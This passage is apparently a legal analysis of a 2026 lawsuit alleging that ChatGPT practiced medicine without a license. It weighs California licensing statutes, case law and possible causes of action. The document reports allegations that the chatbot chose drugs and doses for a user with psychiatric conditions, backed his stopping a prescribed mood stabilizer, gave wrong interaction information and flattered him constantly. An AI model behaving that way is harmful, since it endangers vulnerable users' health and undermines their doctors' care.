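# Rosenthal's lawsuit against OpenAI and the claim that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license

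## What does Rosenthal say happened, and where does the case stand?

David Rosenthal, 39, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco civil court in October 2026 over medical advice he says ChatGPT gave him. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose drugs and doses and supported his decision to stop a mood stabilizer his doctor had prescribed. His mental health worsened, and he spent weeks in hospital in 2025. He claims the advice was the unlicensed practice of medicine, which means diagnosing, treating or prescribing for a person without the license that state law requires.

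States normally enforce their medical licensing laws themselves, by prosecuting unlicensed people or ordering them to stop. Rosenthal is a private individual, and the supposed practitioner is software. His case therefore raises the questions of whether a chatbot's output can be medical practice and, if so, whether a user can hold the company liable.

A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit and sets out what the plaintiff alleges and asks for. The plaintiff does not have to prove any of it when filing. The details of Rosenthal's complaint here come from press reports, not from the document itself. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* is the American report. Al Bayan's *«تشات جي بي تي» متهم بمزاولة الطب دون ترخيص* (2026), an Arabic account from a Dubai newspaper, draws on CBS News. Samanyolu Haber's *ChatGPT'nin tıbbi tavsiyesi hastanelik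 etti* (2026), a Turkish account, came out a day after Al Bayan's and has several details that Al Bayan lacks. Those details are less certain, because Samanyolu Haber names no other outlet that carried them and contradicts Al Bayan on where Rosenthal lives.

### The alleged events

According to Al Bayan, before Rosenthal used ChatGPT, doctors had diagnosed him with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and he had gone through bouts of depression and symptoms associated with bipolar disorder, in which mood swings between depression and abnormal elation or agitation. Samanyolu Haber mentions only the attention deficit and the depression. The bipolar symptoms help explain the prescription at the center of the case, since mood stabilizers are a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, used to keep episodes from returning.

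Rosenthal began using ChatGPT in June 2025 to write poetry, according to Samanyolu Haber. His use grew heavier, and he says he became dependent on the chatbot. That description comes from press accounts of his complaint, and neither report mentions a clinician's diagnosis.

Rosenthal alleges that at some point he began consulting ChatGPT about which drugs to take, how much to take, and what to do about the treatment his doctor had prescribed. He is alleging individualized advice, meaning advice fitted to one person's condition, drugs and history. Telling a man with Rosenthal's history which drug to pick and how much to take is much closer to what a doctor does than giving a drug's usual dose range, which is more like the general information in a reference book. The press summaries describe individualized replies, but they paraphrase the chats, and the exact wording could greatly strengthen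 or weaken his case.

Samanyolu Haber adds that ChatGPT allegedly gave Rosenthal wrong information about drug interactions. The article does not name the drugs or describe the error. An outside expert would need both details to judge whether the information was wrong and whether it could have hurt him.

The most serious allegation about the advice, as Samanyolu Haber reports it, is that ChatGPT supported Rosenthal's decision to stop taking his mood stabilizer. In Al Bayan's more general account, ChatGPT reassured him when he decided not to follow his doctor's instructions on his prescribed drugs. Both outlets describe the decision as Rosenthal's, and neither reports that ChatGPT proposed stopping the drug. OpenAI will probably use this to argue that he had already made up his mind and might have stopped anyway. Rosenthal's side can answer that a doctor would try to persuade a patient who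 was wavering over a prescription to keep taking it.

He also alleges, according to Al Bayan, that ChatGPT's repeated encouragement and constant praise made his condition worse. His lawyers argue, according to Samanyolu Haber, that OpenAI designed ChatGPT more to increase engagement than to keep users safe, and that this is a particular risk for mental health. These allegations resemble an ordinary complaint about a badly designed product. They have little to do with licensing, and he could make them even if ChatGPT had never discussed a drug.

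Rosenthal entered psychiatric care in 2025 and stayed for several weeks. Al Bayan reports that he was admitted voluntarily but was later placed in a mental health facility involuntarily. American states generally allow involuntary placement only when a person's mental illness makes them dangerous to themselves or others, or unable to meet their own basic needs, so the change suggests that his condition was severe. If he first opened ChatGPT in June and was hospitalized afterwards, at most about seven months passed between the first poem and his admission. The reports do not give the dates of his last dose of the mood stabilizer or his admission, and any argument about cause will depend heavily on the time between them.

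Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT kept giving him medical advice after he left the hospital. This could be one of his more useful allegations, since a user who has just left involuntary care is at obvious risk. How much it helps him depends on whether he told the chatbot about the hospital stay, which neither report addresses.

According to Al Bayan's summary of the complaint, Rosenthal argues that ChatGPT should have declined to advise him on medication and psychiatric conditions and sent him to his own doctor or another qualified professional. This demand goes beyond better answers about drug interactions, since it would rule out even accurate advice about his doses. That fits a claim based on licensing, because treating patients without a license is illegal even when the treatment is good.

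### What the reports leave open

The two longer accounts disagree about where Rosenthal lives. Al Bayan says he is from Washington State, while Samanyolu Haber says he lives in San Francisco. The Washington version is better supported because Al Bayan credits CBS News for its account. Samanyolu Haber may have confused his home with the place where he sued.

Rosenthal's address matters because each state writes its own medical licensing law, and he accuses OpenAI of breaking California's. If he read ChatGPT's replies at home in Washington, his lawyers will need to explain why California's law governs advice that reached a patient in another state, presumably by pointing to OpenAI's presence in San Francisco. His address also affects which court hears the case. Federal courts can hear lawsuits between citizens of different states when more than $75,000 is at stake, but a company sued in its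 home state's courts generally can't use that rule to move the case to federal court. A Washington plaintiff who sues OpenAI in San Francisco therefore has a good chance of staying in state court.

Neither Al Bayan nor Samanyolu Haber gives the filing date, the case number, the names of Rosenthal's lawyers, or any defendant besides OpenAI. Neither quotes any chat messages, names a drug, or reports how much money or what court order Rosenthal wants. The suit was public by October 17, 2026, when Al Bayan published its story.

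Inferring the names of Rosenthal's lawyers from other cases filed that week would probably be a mistake. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 complaints against the company from October 13 and 14, and Rosenthal is not on the list. Four of the 13 are suits by private individuals in San Francisco Superior Court, which the litigation and advocacy group Tech Justice Law filed with other lawyers on October 14. The plaintiffs in those four are James Gates, Garrett Works, Mariah Hill and Mathias Habib.

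It is also unclear which model Rosenthal used. ChatGPT runs on models that OpenAI often replaces. GPT-4o was the default in June 2025 and GPT-5 took over that August, so he may have used either or both. His lawyers will have to establish which if they want to argue that a particular model was unsafe, because the models differ in how readily they agree with users and how they handle medical questions.

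### OpenAI's response

Neither of the two longer reports includes a reply from OpenAI to Rosenthal. The closest is its statement about a similar suit, filed in San Francisco on October 27, 2026, by the parents of a 31-year-old Seattle woman. They allege that their daughter died after following a ChatGPT schedule for reducing her epilepsy medication, and they too accuse OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. 李 (2026), in *ChatGPT害死人 ?*, a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, gives the response from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri. The model in that case, GPT-4o, left the consumer version of ChatGPT on February 13. Pusateri said that newer models are better at recognizing situations that need urgent attention and give clearer next steps, and that OpenAI tests its models with clinicians. He also stressed that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

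OpenAI may well say something similar about Rosenthal. Pointing out that a model was retired in 2026 would do little for its defense, because that does not change what a user read in 2025. The reminder that ChatGPT cannot replace medical care would help more, since it would apply whichever model he used and supports the argument that OpenAI never offered the product as a doctor. Rosenthal would probably answer that a general warning matters little if the same product then helps a user pick a dose.

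### How the case moves from here

After filing a complaint in a California civil case, the plaintiff ordinarily has 60 days to have it formally delivered to the defendant, who then has 30 days to respond. A suit filed in mid-October 2026 could therefore reach the new year before OpenAI had to file anything, so a lack of court activity in the first weeks would not mean the case had stalled.

OpenAI's first substantial move is likely to be a demurrer, a request to throw out a claim because it would fail even if every alleged fact were true. Federal courts use a motion to dismiss for the same purpose. At this stage the judge assumes that ChatGPT supported the decision to stop the mood stabilizer and told Rosenthal which dose to take, and decides whether the law gives him a claim on those facts. The judge does not have to accept the allegation that OpenAI practiced medicine without a license,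 because that is a conclusion of law. Since the claim is so new, the ruling on the demurrer may be the most important in the case.

OpenAI can use a demurrer to challenge the whole complaint or individual causes of action, the separate legal grounds on which Rosenthal sues. A judge could dismiss a claim based on licensing law and keep one based on careless design. Judges commonly let a plaintiff rewrite an inadequate claim at least once. If the judge dismisses everything for good, Rosenthal can appeal. If any claim survives, OpenAI must file an answer that admits or denies the allegations and raises its defenses.

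The two sides then collect evidence in a stage called discovery, which should fill the gaps in the press accounts. The chat logs would show what Rosenthal asked, how much of his history he disclosed, and what ChatGPT wrote back. His lawyers would seek OpenAI's internal records on testing and on how it expected the models to handle questions about medication. OpenAI would seek his medical records. Patients can normally keep conversations with a psychiatrist out of court, but a person who sues over his own mental condition gives up much of that protection. OpenAI could also ask the judge to order a psychiatric examination. Both sides would take sworn testimony from the doctors who treated him and hire experts.

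After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling the judge can make without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. Any remaining claims go to trial unless the parties settle. In a California civil trial, the plaintiff has to show that his version is more likely true than not, and nine of twelve jurors are enough for a verdict.

### JCCP 5431

Many of the California state lawsuits over ChatGPT are now part of a coordinated proceeding, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (JCCP 5431). California allows coordination when civil cases in different courts share a significant question of fact or law. The head of the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, assigns a single judge, who can rule once on an issue shared by many cases and run one round of discovery on the defendant's documents. Unlike in a class action,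 each plaintiff keeps a separate case, with separate facts, injuries and damages.

Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says the plaintiffs in the proceeding are seeking accountability for psychological, financial and physical injuries tied to ChatGPT's design and deployment. Bernard and Hendrix report that the group and its partners had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California state courts before October 2026, and many of those are now in JCCP 5431. Tech Justice Law expects its four new cases to join them.

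None of the reports on Rosenthal describes his case as part of the proceeding, and filing in San Francisco does not add it automatically. Someone has to ask to add a later case, the parties can object, and the judge in charge decides. His allegations about praise, dependence and design for engagement overlap with the other plaintiffs' claims, so one side or the other will probably ask. If the judge agrees, Rosenthal would gain access to evidence that other lawyers have already obtained from OpenAI, but he would have to fit his claim about drugs and licensing into a schedule built around many other people's cases.

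## What counts as practicing medicine in California, and does advice on doses fit?

Rosenthal's licensing claim depends on what California counts as practicing medicine. Samanyolu Haber does not report which section of the state's code he relies on, but the main prohibition is Section 2052 of the Business and Professions Code, which makes practicing medicine without a license a crime. Legislators wrote it with human healers in mind, and California's appellate courts have apparently never applied it to a chatbot.

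### The elements of Section 2052

California's *Business and Professions Code section 2052*, reproduced in full by Public.Law, forbids an unlicensed person to practice, or try to practice, "any system or mode of treating the sick or afflicted in this state." It also forbids advertising such a practice or holding oneself out as practicing, which means presenting oneself to the public as able or entitled to practice. It separately forbids an unlicensed person to diagnose, treat, operate for or prescribe for someone's condition.

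The word "or" connects these verbs, so any one is enough. This helps Rosenthal, because human doctors had already diagnosed him and neither of the longer press accounts reports that ChatGPT diagnosed anything new. His claim can rest on "treats" and "prescribes for." An argument based on holding out looks less promising, since the same accounts do not mention ChatGPT calling itself a doctor. OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT for health questions could change that, though the promotion matters more to the company's defenses.

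The list of conditions is broad and includes ailments, blemishes, injuries and any "other physical or mental condition," so it covers depression, attention deficit and bipolar symptoms. In *Bowland v. Municipal Court* (1976), women who had attended births without a license argued that a woman in labor is not ill. The California Supreme Court agreed that normal childbirth is not a sickness but held that it is a physical condition and that attending it required a license.

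Dosing advice still has to address a condition to count as practicing medicine. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* covers a complaint about a user named Sam, who allegedly received drug suggestions based on the experience he wanted. That complaint also calls the dosing advice unlicensed practice of medicine, but a person who helps someone get high is not obviously treating an ailment. Rosenthal has a better argument if he asked about drugs for his depression or mood swings, though the press accounts don't make clear whether all his questions were about those.

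The phrase "in this state" could be a problem for a plaintiff from Washington. It comes directly after "the sick or afflicted," which suggests that the patient must be in California. States also generally treat remote care as taking place where the patient is. The ban on diagnosing, treating and prescribing does not include the phrase, so Rosenthal's lawyers would do better to rely on that part. They would still face the usual presumption that a state's laws cover only conduct within its borders.

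The missing license should be the easiest element to prove. Section 2052 exempts people licensed under another law to do the same act, such as pharmacists and nurse practitioners, but OpenAI has no such license either.

An offender faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in county jail, or both. Prosecutors can also charge the offense as a felony, for which Shouse Law, a criminal defense firm, lists terms of 16 months, two years or three years. The firm puts the maximum misdemeanor fine at $1,000, but Section 2052 sets a single maximum of $10,000. A company can't be jailed, and the fine would be trivial for OpenAI. Section 2052 matters to Rosenthal because it might support a civil claim, and its last subdivision leaves other legal remedies open.

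### Diagnosis, titles and exemptions

Section 2038 defines diagnosis for the whole chapter on medicine. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 2038*, the term includes any attempt "by any method, device, or procedure whatsoever" to establish whether a person has a physical or mental disorder. This applies even when the service is free, so OpenAI could not avoid the definition by arguing that some users pay nothing. The definition also covers using machines to make a diagnosis and give the person a conclusion about their condition. Only machines that measure height or weight are exempt.

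Lawmakers added this definition in 1951 to one that the courts already used. The older definition, which a formal opinion of the California Attorney General traces to *People v. Jordan* (1916), was the recognition of a disease from its symptoms. The 1951 definition is broader because it covers any attempt to find out whether a person has a disorder at all. If ChatGPT told Rosenthal that he seemed stable and no longer needed his mood stabilizer, his lawyers could call that a diagnosis, but neither of the longer press accounts reports such a statement.

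Another plaintiff, Scott Winters, alleges much more clearly that ChatGPT diagnosed him. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he uploaded X-rays and lab results, and ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It then allegedly wrote him a personal recovery plan. Reading test results, diagnosing a disease and planning treatment make up most of a doctor's appointment.

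Section 2054 makes it a misdemeanor for an unlicensed person to use "doctor," "physician," "M.D." or similar terms on a sign, business card, letterhead or advertisement in a way that implies a license to practice. Representing oneself as a physician by other means is also an offense. Rosenthal could use this section if ChatGPT claims to be a doctor in his chat logs, but nothing in the press accounts suggests that it does. A newer California law on AI products that pose as clinicians took effect in 2026, after the events he describes.

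The chapter also exempts emergency help and the home use of family remedies, such as a mother giving her son cough syrup (section 2058). Section 2068 lets anyone give nutritional advice, provided they do not go on to treat or cure disease. This second exemption helps Rosenthal because it would be largely unnecessary if advice alone could never count as practicing medicine.

Another exemption, in section 2053.5, lets alternative practitioners such as herbalists and homeopaths work without a medical license. FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code* reproduces the limits, which include bans on setting fractures and on implying to a client that one is a physician. Practitioners who advertise under the exemption must say in the ad that the state has not licensed them. A companion section requires them to give each client a written disclosure and get the client's written acknowledgment.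 OpenAI would have trouble fitting ChatGPT into this exemption, since a general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is very different from a signed form about a practitioner's training and legal status.

### General information and treatment of one person

California does not require a license to write a psychiatry textbook, even one full of starting doses, partly because of how the statutes are worded. Section 2052 concerns the condition "of any person," and section 2038 concerns whether "a person" has a disorder, so both refer to a particular person. A textbook author does not know who will read the book and reaches no conclusion about any reader.

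In the leading California cases, the defendants all dealt with particular people. The cases give examples of what counts as practicing medicine, but they don't settle exactly where the boundary is.

In *People v. Cantor* (1961), an appellate panel upheld a hypnotist's conviction for practicing medicine without a license. He had used hypnosis as a cure. The case helps Rosenthal because the hypnotist worked with words, so OpenAI can't safely argue that treatment requires touching a patient or handing over a drug. OpenAI can point out that a hypnotist works with a person in the room and tries to change them directly, while ChatGPT sends text that the user is free to ignore.

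*People v. Burroughs* (1984) shows that treatment can count as practicing medicine even if the remedy barely resembles ordinary medicine. Burroughs, a self-described healer, treated a young man with leukemia using lemonade, colored lights and deep abdominal massage, and the man died. A jury convicted Burroughs of felony unlicensed practice and of murder. The California Supreme Court overturned only the murder conviction, reasoning that a person could commit the licensing felony without endangering anyone's life. Although his remedies were unusual, Burroughs had put one sick man on a regimen and treated him in person over a period of time.

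In *Magit v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1961), a licensed anesthesiologist let foreign-trained doctors without California licenses give anesthetics to hospital patients under supervision. The California Supreme Court held that they were practicing medicine and that the anesthesiologist had helped them do it. Their medical training was not a defense, so a strong score on a medical exam would not be a defense to a charge under Section 2052, even if ChatGPT's advice was as good as a doctor's. The case is much less helpful for deciding when advice becomes treatment, because injecting an anesthetic is plainly a medical act.

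None of these defendants resembles a website that answers questions, but lawyers who advise the health industry still take the risk seriously. *AI in Health Care*, a commentary on the Winters case by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns health care providers about AI tools that move from informational support into clinical decision making. It advises them to check whether a tool diagnoses, recommends treatments or delivers personalized health plans. This is cautious advice to clients and has no legal force.

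A good test of whether ChatGPT gave individualized advice is whether its answer would have changed if the user had a different history. Addressing a reply to one user is not enough, because every ChatGPT reply goes to one user. If Rosenthal asked for the usual dose of a drug and received the range on the label, anyone else would have got the same answer. If he described his depression, his other drugs and his last bad week, and ChatGPT used those facts to choose a number, the reply was individualized advice.

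### Testing the alleged exchanges

Rosenthal's strongest allegation is probably that ChatGPT advised him on how much to take. Choosing a dose for a particular patient means weighing their condition, their other drugs and their response so far, as doctors do whenever they adjust a prescription. Advice to take a certain amount twice a day, based on what he had disclosed, would fit "treats" well and "prescribes for" reasonably well. Sam's complaint makes the same argument about dosing. But a press paraphrase such as "dosage advice" could describe anything from a personal schedule to the range printed on the label.

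OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT can't prescribe, since in everyday speech prescribing means issuing an order that a pharmacy will fill, and no pharmacy would accept one from a chatbot. But Section 2052 refers to prescribing "for" an ailment, which is closer to the older sense of directing a remedy, and a narrow reading would exclude many of the healers the law has traditionally covered. Even if OpenAI wins this point, the section also covers anyone who "treats" an ailment. Legalfina's *Section § 2050* includes the provision that a medical license authorizes its holder to use drugs or devices "in or upon human beings" and to treat conditions by any other method. OpenAI could say that it never put a drug into anyone, but neither does a psychiatrist who sends a patient home with instructions for taking pills.

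The allegation that ChatGPT helped Rosenthal pick a drug is nearly as strong, if the drug was for his psychiatric condition. Listing common treatments for depression would be general information, but recommending one as the best choice for him would be a treatment decision. How he got the drug also matters. If he took ChatGPT's suggestion to a doctor who prescribed it, a licensed person made the final choice. If he bought the drug without a prescription or had some left over, ChatGPT's advice may have been his only guidance.

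ChatGPT's alleged support for his decision to stop the mood stabilizer is harder to classify. Stopping a drug is as much a part of treatment as starting one. The Medical Board of California, which licenses the state's doctors, reserves responsibility for a patient's overall care, including the treatment options, to licensed physicians in its guidance *Information Pertaining to the Practice of Medicine*. The board wrote this to stop businesses from controlling the doctors who work for them, so it doesn't fit a chatbot neatly, but it still indicates that the board considers choosing among treatments a medical act in itself.

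By Rosenthal's own account, the decision to stop taking the drug was his, which weakens his claim. Friends and relatives often endorse bad medical decisions without being prosecuted for practicing medicine. A reply like "that sounds like a brave choice" would be reckless encouragement but hardly treatment. A reply that assessed his symptoms, concluded that he could manage without the drug and told him how to come off it would be very close to what a psychiatrist does. The parents in the epilepsy case allege something like the second reply. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they say ChatGPT designed the tapering schedule itself. Rosenthal's claim would be considerably stronger if his chats contained a similar plan.

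The allegation that ChatGPT gave wrong information about drug interactions is the weakest under Section 2052. Whether two drugs interact depends mostly on the drugs, and package leaflets and free websites already provide that information. Giving it incorrectly doesn't make it medical practice, because the offense depends on the act and the lack of a license, not on the quality of the advice. The error could help Rosenthal much more in a claim that OpenAI was careless. The allegation would be stronger under Section 2052 if ChatGPT also told him that his own combination of drugs was safe to take.

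His lawyers can also ask the judge to consider the conversations as a whole. If the press accounts are right, ChatGPT discussed with him over several months what he should take, how much, and whether to keep following his doctor's plan. Together, those conversations resemble managing a patient more than any single reply does. OpenAI would presumably respond that if each answer was lawful, the whole series was too.

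### Software, companies and the word "person"

Even if the judge agrees that a human who sent Rosenthal the same messages would have been practicing medicine, OpenAI can object that no human sent them. Section 2052 applies to a "person" and uses the words "himself or herself," and software is not a person under California law.

Rosenthal's best answer is that he is accusing the company. Justia's *CA Bus & Prof Code § 2032* (2025) defines "person" to include corporations, limited liability companies and other organizations, but allows only human beings to hold a medical license. So OpenAI can violate the law even though it could never qualify as a doctor. On this view, ChatGPT is the device that the company uses, and section 2038 expressly covers diagnosis by device.

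California already treats some companies as unlicensed practitioners under its ban on the corporate practice of medicine. Under section 2400 of the same code, corporations have no professional rights or powers, and the Medical Board of California objects to non-physicians owning or operating a business that offers diagnosis or treatment. Shouse Law's *unauthorized practice of medicine* gives the example of two women without medical licenses who own a clinic and are guilty even though a licensed doctor they employ performs all the examinations. The health law firm Garner Health notes that the unlicensed party a doctor illegally assists can be a corporation, and cites *Steinsmith v. Medical Board*, in which the court ruled against a physician over his employment.

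Prosecutors have also won a conviction against a practice's owner who did not treat patients himself. *B&P C 2052*, a guide from the Immigrant Legal Resource Center, describes *People v. Perry* (2010), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of the owner of a medical marijuana practice. The court did not publish the opinion for use as precedent, so Rosenthal's lawyers generally could not cite it.

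OpenAI can distinguish all of these cases because each involved people who examined or treated patients. The ban on corporate practice exists mainly to keep business owners from interfering with a doctor's judgment, and no doctor was involved here. Holding a company responsible for text that no employee wrote or read would go considerably further than holding it responsible for the doctors in its clinic.

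The company could also argue that the user operates the device. Section 2038 counts taking someone's blood pressure as diagnosis, yet nobody thinks the manufacturer of a drugstore blood pressure monitor diagnoses the customers who use it. By that analogy, Rosenthal was treating himself with a tool, which is legal. The comparison has a serious flaw, because the manufacturer has no part in the readings, while OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, receives each question and sends back each answer. That makes OpenAI look more like a laboratory that accepts samples by mail. This may be the hardest part of the licensing claim to predict, and I expect a judge to give it more attention than the wording about "himself or herself."

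Rosenthal could try to avoid the problem by accusing OpenAI of aiding and abetting, which Section 2052 also makes a crime, but that would probably fail. The provision covers someone who helps "another" commit the offense, and ChatGPT cannot have committed it if it is not a person. Rosenthal would need to identify some other unlicensed practitioner, and the press accounts do not mention any.

The licensing rule also poses a problem for Rosenthal's side, because only a human being can get a license. OpenAI could not make individualized medical advice lawful by applying for one, however accurate the advice became. Some judges would see that as the ordinary effect of a law that reserves medicine for human professionals. Others would hesitate to read an old criminal statute as a ban on a whole category of software and would leave the decision to the Legislature. If two readings of a criminal statute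 still seem equally plausible after the usual methods of interpretation, California courts adopt the one that favors the defendant.

### The mental state

Section 2052 does not contain the words "knowingly" or "willfully," and it does not require an injury. The Immigrant Legal Resource Center classifies it as a regulatory offense, a crime that lawmakers create to protect the public and that need not involve moral wrongdoing. When a California criminal statute states no mental element, courts usually require only general intent, which means the defendant intended to do the act. A defendant who wanted to help, or who didn't know a license was necessary, would still be guilty.

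Intent is easy to establish for a human healer, who knows what advice he is giving and to whom. A company's intent normally comes from the people who act for it, and presumably no OpenAI employee knew that Rosenthal existed or what dose ChatGPT suggested. If the relevant act is suggesting a dose to Rosenthal, OpenAI can say that nobody there intended it. If the act is running a service that answers individual medical questions, OpenAI plainly intended that, and the dispute is then whether it meant the service to give answers like the one Rosenthal received.

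Internal records could decide that dispute. Bloomberg Law reports that Sam's complaint alleges ChatGPT regularly gave personally tailored drug advice even though this went against OpenAI's safety metrics. If Rosenthal's lawyers find records showing the same, they could argue that the company knew ChatGPT was giving such advice and kept it running. OpenAI could use the same records to argue that it was trying to prevent those answers, which would be evidence against an intent to give them. A prosecutor would have to prove the point beyond a reasonable doubt. Rosenthal has a lighter burden in civil court, and how much of the criminal offense he must prove depends on which claims he has brought.

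## Which laws and causes of action can carry the claim?

The press coverage does not list Rosenthal's causes of action. Al Bayan reports that he accuses ChatGPT of breaking laws against providing medical services without a license, and CBS News says the suit alleges that ChatGPT violated California law in advising him on treatment, but neither names a statute. This section describes the causes of action California law offers to someone with his allegations, and his lawyers may have chosen only some of them.

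In a similar case, the first page of Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists two counts of strict product liability and two of ordinary negligence, followed by negligence under the "Cal. Business Code," violation of the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), and negligent undertaking. The lawyers apparently use the business code as part of a negligence claim rather than suing directly for violating it.

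The table covers the routes that depend on licensing law or on the advice itself.

| Route | What the plaintiff must show | What the plaintiff can win |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | OpenAI owed him a duty of care, fell short of it and caused his injury | Damages for medical bills, lost income and suffering |
| Negligence with the presumption in Evidence Code section 669 | The same, except that breaking a safety statute takes the place of other proof of carelessness | The same damages |
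| "Unlawful" branch of the UCL | A business practice broke some other law and cost him money or property | Return of money OpenAI got from him, and a court order to change the practice |
| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI took on a protective service, performed it carelessly, and raised his risk or led him to rely on it | Damages for physical harm and its consequences |
| Code of Civil Procedure section 1029.8 | He has already won damages for an injury caused by unlicensed services | Up to $10,000 extra, and possibly his legal fees |

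### Suing directly under Section 2052

Section 2052 sets out fines and jail terms but has no provision for compensating patients. Prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and a patient can't take over that role by filing a civil suit.

A person harmed by a violation of a California statute can sue under it only if legislators meant to allow such suits. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that a card dealer could not sue his employer under a state law that bars employers from taking workers' tips, because neither the law's wording nor its history clearly showed that intent. The court added that he might have other claims over the same money.

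Section 2052 would probably fail the same test. Its last subdivision says that its penalties do not rule out other remedies, but this only preserves remedies found elsewhere in the law. Legislators have been much more explicit in other licensing laws. For example, Section 7031 of the same code lets customers of an unlicensed building contractor sue to recover everything they paid.

Section 1029.8 of the Code of Civil Procedure is probably the best evidence of what legislators wanted for patients. It applies when an unlicensed person injures someone by performing services that require a license, and it covers the health professions. The court triples the injured person's damages, though the increase cannot exceed $10,000, and may order the defendant to pay the injured person's legal fees if that person wins. But the section states that it does not create an additional cause of action, so legislators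 chose to increase what victims of unlicensed practitioners could win in an existing kind of lawsuit.

Rosenthal's lawyers should still want to use section 1029.8. The extra $10,000 would hardly matter in a case about weeks of psychiatric care, but the attorney's fees could be very large, and each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own. The section exempts defendants who believed in good faith that they had the right license, but OpenAI could not use that exemption because it has never claimed to have a medical license.

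Rosenthal has some support in *Angie M. v. Superior Court* (1995), where a California appeals court said that violating a criminal statute that embodies a public policy generally gives victims a right to sue. But the decision is older than *Lu*, comes from a lower court, and concerned the sexual abuse of a teenager, conduct for which victims could already sue. A separate count for violating Section 2052 would therefore be easy to challenge by demurrer. He would do better to use the section to support an existing cause of action.

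### Negligence per se under Evidence Code section 669

A plaintiff who sues for negligence usually has to show what a reasonably careful person would have done and how the defendant fell short. That would be difficult here, because chatbot companies have no long-established custom for handling questions about psychiatric drugs. Under negligence per se, a court presumes that a defendant who broke a safety statute failed to use reasonable care. If the rule applied, Rosenthal could rely on Section 2052 instead of asking the jury to choose between competing experts on careful chatbot design.

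Section 669 of California's Evidence Code has four requirements:

1. The defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation.
2. The violation proximately caused the injury, which means that it contributed to the injury and the connection was close enough to justify liability.
3. The injury came from the kind of event that lawmakers wanted the statute to prevent.
4. The injured person belonged to the group that lawmakers wanted to protect.

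Jurors normally decide the first two, while the judge decides the third and fourth as questions of law. OpenAI could therefore challenge those two in a demurrer, before anyone has seen the chat logs.

The reported advice about the mood stabilizer is a good test of these requirements. Suppose Rosenthal described his symptoms and said he wanted to stop the drug, and ChatGPT replied that he seemed stable enough to manage without it. He then stopped, his condition worsened and he entered the hospital. This version is more favorable to him than what the press accounts establish, since they report only that ChatGPT supported or reassured him.

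On these facts, Rosenthal has a reasonable argument that there was a violation, since ChatGPT would have assessed one person's condition and approved a change in his treatment. He would have to show that a violation was more likely than not, but he would not need a criminal conviction. He would also have to persuade the judge that Section 2052 covers a company whose software wrote the reply.

To prove causation, Rosenthal must show that the reply influenced his decision to stop taking the pills and that stopping helped bring on the crisis. If he had thrown the pills away before he read the reply, this part of the claim fails, even if the reply was plainly illegal. Rosenthal will also say that the advice is what must have caused the injury, while OpenAI will say it is the missing license, which did not change a word of what he read. Courts have disagreed on this question since the 1920s.

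A relapse after bad guidance about a psychiatric drug is clearly the kind of injury that medical licensing laws are meant to prevent. Legislators require licenses largely because untrained people can make patients sicker. OpenAI might argue that the law targets only quacks who deceive patients about their qualifications, and that Rosenthal knew he was using software. But Section 2052 forbids unlicensed treatment even when the patient knows the provider has no license, so that reading seems too narrow.

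He should also belong to the protected group, because he had a psychiatric condition and sought help with it. But he may live in Washington State, and OpenAI could argue that California's legislators meant to protect patients in California and left Washington to protect its own patients.

Rosenthal would lose most of the benefit of this route if the judge applied Washington's negligence law. Washington abolished negligence per se for most statutes in 1986. A jury there may treat a violation as evidence of carelessness, but the law presumes carelessness only in a few cases, such as drunk driving. California judges choose between two states' laws by asking which state's interests would suffer more if its law did not apply, and they may apply different states' laws to different issues. To argue for California law, Rosenthal's lawyers would stress that OpenAI designed and ran ChatGPT from San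 Francisco.

His other allegations fit section 669 less well. He says constant praise and encouragement from ChatGPT made his condition worse. If the praise caused the crisis, rather than the drug advice, the injury has little to do with the dangers of unlicensed medicine. California's psychology licensing law might fit better. Section 2903 of the Business and Professions Code forbids practicing psychology without a license and defines that practice to include treating emotional and mental disorders. It would not help with the allegation about the mood stabilizer, because the same law excludes prescribing drugs from the practice of psychology.

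ArentFox Schiff advises health care organizations to check their AI tools against Section 2903 as well as Section 2052. Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now* similarly calls chatbots that advise people on depression or anxiety "unlicensed digital therapists." Rosenthal would still need to show that ChatGPT did something like therapy, and agreeing with everything a user writes is not obviously a psychological method.

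### Rebutting the presumption

If Rosenthal proves all four elements, the burden of proof shifts to OpenAI. Under Section 669, OpenAI can then answer by proving that it did what a person of ordinary prudence who wanted to obey the law might reasonably have done in the same circumstances. The section allows one other answer, which concerns children and is irrelevant here.

The leading example is *Alarid v. Vanier* (1958), in which a driver's brakes failed and he hit another car. He had broken a state law requiring working brakes, but brakes can fail even when a driver maintains them properly. The California Supreme Court held that he could rebut the presumption of negligence by showing that he had done what a reasonable driver who wanted to comply would do.

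OpenAI could try to treat ChatGPT's reply as a similar breakdown by presenting evidence that it trained the model to refer users to doctors, tested it with clinicians and fixed the failures it found. This evidence would be persuasive if replies like Rosenthal's were rare, but much less so if OpenAI knew that ChatGPT often gave individualized advice about doses and let this continue, since a company trying to obey the licensing law would presumably have stopped it.

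Accurate advice alone would not rebut the presumption, because rebuttal depends on whether OpenAI made a reasonable effort to comply with the law. Accuracy would matter more to causation, because accurate advice is less likely to have made Rosenthal ill.

### A cause of action or only a presumption?

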